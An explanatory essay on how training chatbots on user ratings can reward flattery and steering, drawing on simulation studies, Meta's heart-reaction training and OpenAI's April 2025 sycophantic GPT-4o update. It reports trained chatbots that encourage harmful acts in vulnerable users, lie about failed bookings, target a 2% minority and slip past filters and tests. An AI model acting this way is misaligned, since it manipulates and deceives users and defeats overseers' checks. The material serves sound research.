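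None of these tests is conclusive alone. Users who learn of an omission may lower their rating out of annoyance, even if they would have made the same choice with full information. Regret depends partly on luck, so researchers would need to randomly assign users to receive firm or balanced answers and compare regret between the two groups. Sharma and colleagues, who had only transcripts of finished conversations, recommend interviews and randomised trials for future research.

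## How training on ratings can reward steering

A thumbs rating that fails to reveal steering can lead a company to keep a bad model. If the company also trains on the rating, Mara's thumbs-up affects how the next model talks to other users.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

A chatbot writes an answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next piece a probability. It calculates those probabilities using billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

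Mara's thumbs-up can affect the weights in two ways. The developer can add her conversation to a set of good examples, and training makes similar answers more likely in similar conversations. Or the developer can use her rating, along with many others, to train a preference model. This model predicts whether new answers would get a thumbs-up, and its predictions are used as the reward, so her rating also affects answers that nobody has rated.

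The training procedure gets the text of the conversation and the rating, but not the reason for it. One user may click the thumbs-up because the chatbot helped her work out what she wanted, and another because it talked her into wanting something else. Both clicks count as a 1, so the procedure reinforces both answers equally.

Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this standard setup to study how models come to endorse users' false beliefs. If training works perfectly, the result is:

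new odds of answer A against answer B = old odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot validates users like Mara in 10% of its answers and gives balanced advice in the other 90%. If these users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the validating answers and 60% of the balanced ones, and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of validation from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, so the chatbot validates them 45% of the time. The result would be the same whether users liked the validating answers because the advice was excellent or because the answers convinced them on the spot that their partners had wronged them.

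The effect of training also depends on how likely the model was to give an answer beforehand, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never gives. A preference model may also fail to reflect users' enthusiasm for disempowering answers. The one that Sharma and colleagues tested scored such answers about the same as others.

### Why it pays to tell users apart

A user is gameable if a chatbot can use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. In an invented example, 2% of users are gameable. An honest answer pleases 60% of all users, while a validating answer pleases 80% of gameable users and 40% of the others.

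| What the chatbot does | Gameable users pleased | Other users pleased | All users pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the honest answer | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Gives everyone the validating answer | 80% | 40% | 40.8% |
| Validates only gameable users | 80% | 60% | 60.4% |

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, ratings favour honesty by a wide margin. Validation would win only if more than half of all users were gameable. But a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart does best by validating the 2% and being honest with everyone else. If g is the gameable share, the gain is:

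g × (80 − 60) = 20g percentage points

This is positive for any share above zero. A smaller minority makes the gain smaller, but never turns it into a loss.

An A/B test could easily miss a gain of 0.4 points. With 10,000 ratings for each version, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.7 points. The company would need about 235,000 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A large company could collect that many, but it would then see that users liked the new version slightly better, which would be a reason to launch it.

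Training can pick up a pattern that an A/B test misses because training adjusts the chatbot's answers to each kind of conversation, while the test averages over all of them. Among gameable users, the gap between the two answers is 20 points. With the same formula and β as before, the chatbot would go from validating 10% of the time to 45% with gameable users and 1.5% with everyone else, even if nobody at the company intended this.

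In practice, a chatbot has to guess who is gameable. In this example, validating the wrong person lowers the rating as much as validating the right one raises it, so validation raises ratings on average only with users who are more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among others to justify validation. A request such as "just tell me I'm right" might be that informative, but Mara's first message probably wasn't. The incentive exists whatever share of users is gameable, but a chatbot can act on it only if users reveal enough about themselves.

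### Four simulated settings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce such behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on simulated feedback in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
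|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Feels drawn to something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or violence | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
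| Political-questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote any user replies to the chatbot and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10 in every setting except action-advice, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only examples marked good or bad. Many other methods need two answers to the same prompt, which thumbs ratings do not provide. In a typical round, the chatbot held 160 conversations. The researchers labeled the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on those 20 before the next round.

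The original model had behaved well except in some action-advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, changed in similar ways.

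Action-advice is the closest of the four to Mara's case because its users had not made up their minds and the chatbot influenced them partly by leaving things out. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the chatbot mostly told users what they already wanted to hear.

### Targeting 2% of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. The researchers' summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, calls this assumption "highly unrealistic". For therapy-talk, they therefore added users who gave low ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

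The chatbot had unusually good information about who was gameable. It received notes on each user, much as a commercial chatbot may remember earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Williams and colleagues then tried other clues, with half of the users gameable:

- When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
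- When the chatbot had no notes and the user's first message gave little away, it struggled to tell the groups apart in a single exchange but managed easily in two.
- When gameable and other users began identically, the chatbot had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The 2% experiment used clear clues, and the experiments with weaker clues had many gameable users, so it is uncertain whether a chatbot would learn to target a small minority based on weak clues. With the invented ratings above, guesses as rough as 75% and 20% would raise the average rating by 5.5 points if half of users were gameable, but lower it by about 3.6 points if only 2% were. Williams and colleagues expect those percentages to change with the share of gameable users.

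### Safety training and filters

A developer might try to prevent this by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Williams and colleagues did so, and in one version these examples made up 75% of the data. The chatbot remained almost as harmful in therapy-talk but scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

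The tests were poor at detecting harmful behaviour even without the added safety data. Scores often barely changed after training on gameable feedback, and they did not change at all for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users. A general test is unlikely to include the clues about a user that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, however highly users had rated them. Each of the four versions of this filter they tried helped in some settings, but none was best in all of them. In the booking-assistance setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users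 couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. A filter would have a similar problem with Mara's conversation, where no single message is bad enough to reject.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. But they pressed the chatbot very hard in their instructions to explain its motives, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

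### What the simulation leaves out

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the instructions for the simulated raters. Their results therefore show what training can do when such users exist, but not how many real users have these weaknesses. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does.

Some details of the experiments made harmful behaviour easier to learn. The booking tool failed every time, and in the action-advice setting, users who did the harmful thing then had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The researchers call both details unrealistic. User ratings were also the only reward in the basic experiments, whereas commercial developers usually combine them with other measures.

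The model's small size and the short conversations may also have made it harder. An eight-billion-parameter model is probably worse than today's leading chatbots at working out what a user wants to hear. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method, so the experiment provides little evidence about gradual steering over ten exchanges, as in Mara's case.

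### Later experiments with other models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted every setting except booking-assistance, made half of the users gameable and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more harmfully each model behaved with gameable users than with others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in therapy-talk (rank correlation −0.84) and grow with it in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72).

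Further tests linked this reversal to the design of the settings, including whether the chatbot had the role of a therapist and whether it had to infer that a user was gameable. This may be because larger models are more careful when their notes describe a vulnerable patient but also better at reading hints in a message. We can't tell from these results whether the much larger models now in use would be safer or more dangerous.

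The training method also affects whether harmful answers are reinforced. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, in their case five. Training can reinforce a harmful answer only if it appears among those five, so a model that rarely gives harmful answers has some protection. Williams and colleagues used KTO, which in their setup picks the best-rated conversations from a larger pool, so one rare harmful conversation with a high rating can be enough to reinforce the behavior.

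This protection may not last. A four-billion-parameter model showed no increase in harmful behaviour for the first half of its training, then a sharp rise. However, larger models in therapy-talk often got high ratings from gameable users without encouraging harm, because these users also liked a better tone or more personal advice. Training on ratings rewards steering only where steering gets higher ratings than the safe answers the model can find.

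In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what a chatbot learns when it can't easily tell users apart. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from zero to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

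Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each ten-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three to four points. The models also reassured more of the posters who were not at fault, so they had become more lenient with both groups but no worse at telling them apart.

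Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. Reassurance of at-fault posters rose by about 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't. But when the chatbot knew users' goals during training, it reassured at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. Williams and colleagues found the same targeting.

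In the invented example, validating everyone raises average approval only if more than half of users are gameable, but Zhang and colleagues saw leniency spread at much lower shares. One reason they give is that the model rarely challenged users during training, so ratings had little chance to reward it for doing so. Users who aren't gameable may also mind validation less than the example assumes. If their approval fell only from 60% to 55%, validating everyone would raise average approval once 20% of users were gameable.

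This kind of training could affect Mara even if she is not gameable. She wrote that perhaps she was being unfair, and a chatbot trained on ratings from people who wanted approval is more likely to reassure her.

Standard sycophancy and empathy tests also missed this change. Zhang and colleagues examined six publicly released models with similar training. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six more often reassured at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The main experiments again used simulated users, and a Reddit verdict is only a rough measure of who was at fault.

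### When the conversation changes the rater

In all of these simulations, researchers fixed what users wanted in advance, but a real conversation can change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case mathematically.

The usual theory of reinforcement learning describes a system that acts, moves from one state to another and collects reward under a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same person can therefore score the same action differently before and after the system has influenced them.

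In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who at first does not want to see them. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each one scores +100. If showing him nothing scores zero, the total after n steps is:

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

From the third step on, the system collects more reward by converting Bob than by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the person would give a higher long-run average reward after being changed, then influencing them is the best strategy over a long enough period, because the system gives up reward only while changing them and collects the higher reward from then on.

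Training a system to consider only the next step does not remove the incentive to steer users. Clickbait gets a click immediately, while users lose trust only later. Training the system to consider later steps would discourage clickbait, but it would also reward slower kinds of influence.

A rating at the end of a conversation creates a stronger incentive to influence the user, because the user has already been influenced when they give it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "final reward" and consider standard training on human preferences similar to it. Bob's initial −100 no longer counts because the converted Bob does all the scoring, so influencing him is rewarded even in a single step. Mara was undecided when she opened the chat but had made up her mind before she clicked the thumbs-up. A rating from her months later might be less favourable, but it would also come from someone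 the conversation had changed.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections do not count |
| The person at the start | It can lock in early views, or lead to a life the person comes to dislike |
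| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them develop beyond that |
| The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Very little may be allowed |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Sometimes only doing nothing is allowed |

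The theory shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but real training may never produce it. The mathematics alone also can't show whether influence is harmful because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the same equations can describe influence that most people would welcome. For example, a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy maths also changes what the pupil wants and earns better ratings as a result.

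### Training on real users' reactions

Apart from accounts of the GPT-4o update of April 2025, few publications describe training a chatbot on real user feedback. One that does, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, describes training a chatbot to earn "Love Reactions", the heart emoji that users can attach to Meta AI's answers. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a preference model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A live A/B test then compared three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

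| Weight on hearts in training | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases are relative, so 28% means a rise from 0.100% of answers to 0.128%. According to the paper's introduction, hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% rise scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and its safety score also fell. The claim is closer to true for the version with the smaller weight, although that version also did somewhat worse.

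Training can reward something that merely accompanies a good rating, as it did with goodbyes. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the largest weight sometimes said it repeatedly to users who were not leaving. People can easily spot this fault by reading a few conversations, but a habit of taking users' side in quarrels would have been harder to spot because the answers would have looked much more normal.

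Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues report that the chatbot's tone became more positive, but they don't report whether its advice became more one-sided. Users may have given more hearts because the chatbot offered the same advice in kinder words, because it validated them more, or both.

The preference model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for saying no. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counteract this.

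*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, concludes that models trained to predict thumbs-up are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often didn't rate clarifying questions and rated only the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give ratings at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so these models could score an answer by its topic instead of its quality.

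After a failed experiment, the team used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, which probably weakens users' influence on the chatbot but does not remove it. The bias against questions is especially relevant to steering. If Mara's chatbot had asked what Tom was like after her operation, the question might have changed the course of the conversation, but she probably would not have given it a thumbs-up.

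### Why developers still use the feedback

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, the usual alternative to user feedback, have their own bias, because they judge answers by guidelines that researchers write and may not want what users want. User feedback is cheap and plentiful, and it comes from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. In Meta's data, answers likely to earn hearts also tended to score well for helpfulness. Even in the invented example with gameable users, a developer who had to choose one answer for everybody would learn from ratings that honesty pleases more people.

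Direct feedback also avoids some errors that a preference model introduces. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes live tests of a video recommender in which watch time rose by 0.61% after training on users' actual behaviour and by 0.54% after training on a reward model's predictions. The paper argues that real feedback reduces the risk of a system exploiting flaws in the reward model. That is plausible for a fault like the repeated goodbyes, because few users would give a heart to a fifth goodbye, but real feedback does not help when the system exploits the user's own judgement.

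Paid annotators can be manipulated too. Williams and colleagues point out that they have limited information and attention, and cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators. But a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. An annotator would also read Mara's conversation without having just quarrelled with anyone, and might notice that the operation was no longer being discussed.

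Developers can limit the risk while still using user feedback, for example by giving it a small weight. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A developer could also train on ratings of code, where users can check the result, and leave out ratings of personal advice. That may not fully protect people who ask for personal advice, because behaviour learned in one setting can spread to another. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained only on action-advice also lied about failed bookings.

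## How a flattering GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's checks in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It released the update to everyone, but began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people too much. Both critics and defenders of user feedback can cite the case, because users had rated the model favourably but OpenAI withdrew it after users complained.

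OpenAI published two accounts, a short one as it withdrew the update and a longer one on 2 May. In the longer one, OpenAI admits that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, much as Mara's chatbot did on the night she decided to leave. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the internal decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

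### The checks before launch

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and the winner, which staff called HH, became the April release.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | How the update did |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally well |
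| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Some found it slightly off |

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The safety tests looked for malicious use, so they didn't cover flattering replies to someone who asks whether to leave a partner.

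The A/B test added little protection, because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. It also counted return visits, but people return to chatbots that flatter them as well as to those that help them. In research by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may chat more, but the finding is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

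The two sources disagree about how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users with over-the-top language and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team had that discussion outside the formal tests. But the company has a motive to remember a warning it overruled as vague, while the employees who gave it have a motive to remember it as precise.

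OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision. The choice was more reasonable than it looks now, because managers had to weigh user data against the impressions of a few colleagues, and a company that dropped every update its testers found odd would also lose some good ones.

### What OpenAI believes about the cause

OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It is less certain about the effect, but believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

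The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each of these changes had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. As an invented example, suppose training scores a balanced answer ten points above a flattering one, and each of three changes narrows that lead by four points. The balanced answer still wins by six points after any single change, but the flattering answer wins by two when all three are combined. Engineers who tested each change separately would see the balanced answer win in every test.

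OpenAI gave no figure for the weight of the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell whether it was the main cause of the flattery or a minor one that added just enough to the others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report with more certainty in the Times that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to having given too much weight to exchanges users liked. To confirm this, OpenAI would need to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, but neither the company nor the Times describes such an experiment.

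It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as a reward before. In its shorter account, OpenAI describes the ratings as already in use to shape its models, but in the longer one it presents the thumbs reward as an addition. It may have used the ratings differently before, such as to choose training examples. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had used the reward and commented that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

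### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder reported that he also admitted it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. Users complained straight away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

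OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback. On Sunday, Altman called the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. The company did not want to restore an earlier version because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that OpenAI also considered sycophantic.

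The first warnings about this behaviour had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as nobody else did. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the behaviour on the company's radar. These self-reports were useful only because somebody read them and found them odd. If the senders had rated their conversations instead, they would presumably have given a thumbs-up.

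Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Like the complaints to the FTC, these cases don't show whether ChatGPT caused the crises or how common they were, and some may have involved other versions of the model. But the reporters describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer, long after public complaints had led OpenAI to roll back the update.

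### What OpenAI has said since

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed its admission that it had lacked such tests and hoped it would now build one for every goal it sets its models. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release. These volunteers probably resemble the vocal users who complained in April, so they could catch another obvious fault early, but people who confide in the chatbot privately are less likely to sign up.

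In its shorter account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In August, it reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of either. It also still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won.

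OpenAI also wrote in its August statement that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", a question very close to Mara's, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead of giving an answer. This would probably have helped Mara, although a chatbot can also steer by leaving something off the list of pros. Thumbs ratings are a poor way to teach a chatbot to ask questions, since the CharacterFlywheel team found that users often leave clarifying questions unrated.

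GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default three days after that statement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, a random sample of answers suggested that sycophancy had fallen by 69% in answers to free users and 75% in answers to paying users.

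These tests are a clear improvement on April, when OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before launch. However, the percentages are relative, so they don't show how often either model was sycophantic. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so the model may have learned to avoid the kinds of sycophancy that the scoring detects. If those are mainly gushing praise, training could remove the sycophancy that users would have noticed and leave the rest.

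Many users then found GPT-5 too cold, so OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", and announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the announcement. If the tests were sound, OpenAI handled the complaints as a company should, by giving users the tone they asked for and checking separately that the advice had not become more flattering.

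Commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month OpenAI also released an update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, to help ChatGPT respond to people in distress. OpenAI reported that answers falling short of its standards decreased by 65% to 80%.

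OpenAI still uses feedback to adjust ChatGPT's manner. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the March 2026 update "directly reflects user feedback" and focuses on tone, relevance and flow, where problems do not always show up in benchmarks. That same month, TechRadar (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting back on teaser-style phrasing, which hints at more to keep the user reading. Users can judge for themselves whether a reply has either kind of fault.

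OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, differently for visible and less visible faults. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra repeated those errors significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested for emotional reliance with simulated users who hold long conversations and react to the model's answers, and Astra improved on this test too. Both tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so neither can show how often the problems occur in ordinary use. A person can also be steered without becoming emotionally reliant.

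### Whether user feedback failed or worked

The case for user feedback rests on how quickly complaints worked. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery and its managers overruled the staff who sensed a problem, but users made the fault obvious within a weekend. They complained about silly praise, and OpenAI withdrew the whole model, which also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Few users needed to have noticed these more serious faults for their complaints to remove them.

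Public complaints could reveal the flattery more easily than an A/B test, partly because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 had posted a complaint, there would have been 5,000 posts, while an A/B test with 100,000 users would have produced about one. A test also averages everyone's reactions, so a few appalled users barely affect the result, whereas a single post can prompt thousands of people to try the same prompt themselves.

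However, the complaints led OpenAI to withdraw only the most conspicuous version. GG had been the default for about a month before HH without enough outcry to force OpenAI to withdraw it, and OpenAI restored it afterwards. Users noticed that HH was worse than GG, but they couldn't judge from that comparison how sycophantic GG already was. Public pressure doesn't always favour the less flattering model either. Some users protested when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, at which point Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people may still have been using it every day.

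HH was easy to catch partly because the chatbot changed so suddenly. Users could compare Friday's chatbot with the one they had talked to on Wednesday. They get no such contrast when steering is slow, because each answer resembles the one before.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an absurd habit can last a long time if it grows gradually. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

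After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first check, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and picked up the habit too.

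OpenAI could find the word "goblin" with a text search, but that method would not show when a chatbot stops mentioning that Tom nursed Mara through an operation. To find such omissions, the company would have to compare what users told the chatbot with how the chatbot used that information.

The April flattery was also crude enough to recognise in one answer and common enough for other people to reproduce. Anyone who doubted a screenshot could test the chatbot with a bad business idea. But if a friend typed Mara's first message into another account, the chatbot might remember different things about the friend and give balanced advice, making Mara's complaint look exaggerated. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to target 2% of simulated users would have behaved well with almost anyone who tried to check it.

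People might still notice slow steering when a few conversations become extreme. The people who emailed Altman in March weren't complaining, but their messages were strange enough for OpenAI to investigate. But if Mara wrote to thank the company for helping her leave an unhappy relationship, the employee who read her email would probably be pleased and see no reason to investigate.

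## Measurements that do not depend on the user noticing

A company can ask Mara what she thinks of Tom before and after the conversation, instead of asking what she thinks of the chatbot. It can then compare her answers to see whether her opinion changed, even if she did not notice.

### Beliefs before and after a conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment of this kind with 488 people in the United States. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how true they found eight statements and how confident they were. Each person then chose a topic to discuss with a chatbot from a few on which both ratings were low. The chatbot had instructions to steer people towards a harmful aim without revealing it, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make high-risk decisions. After sending seven to ten messages, participants rated the statement on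 that topic again.

About half of the participants also saw warnings from an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and began labelling each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a label to see the manipulative phrase and the hidden aim it might serve. Participants without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so a developer who asked only how sure people felt would have seen no difference.

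The warnings clearly had an effect, because the researchers assigned them at random and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points. It is less clear how much of the 15.3-point shift the chatbot caused. Unlike the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers also chose topics on which people's first ratings were low. Ratings that are low partly by chance tend to rise when people give them again, so some of the shift might have happened without any manipulation. The warnings may also have led some people to reject advice they would have accepted from a neutral adviser.

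At the end, the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden aim and asked participants to rate the advice again, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | No warnings, before the reveal | No warnings, after | Warnings, before the reveal | Warnings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |

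This comes close to a direct test of steering, much like Salvi and colleagues' disclosure of the sponsored books. The unwarned participants thought less of the advice once they knew its aim, but their average helpfulness rating was still just above the middle of the scale. Some may have considered the advice sound whatever its motive, while others may have lowered their ratings mainly because a researcher had just told them that the chatbot was manipulative. The researchers did not ask for the belief rating again after the reveal, so we can't tell whether the 15-point shift lasted.

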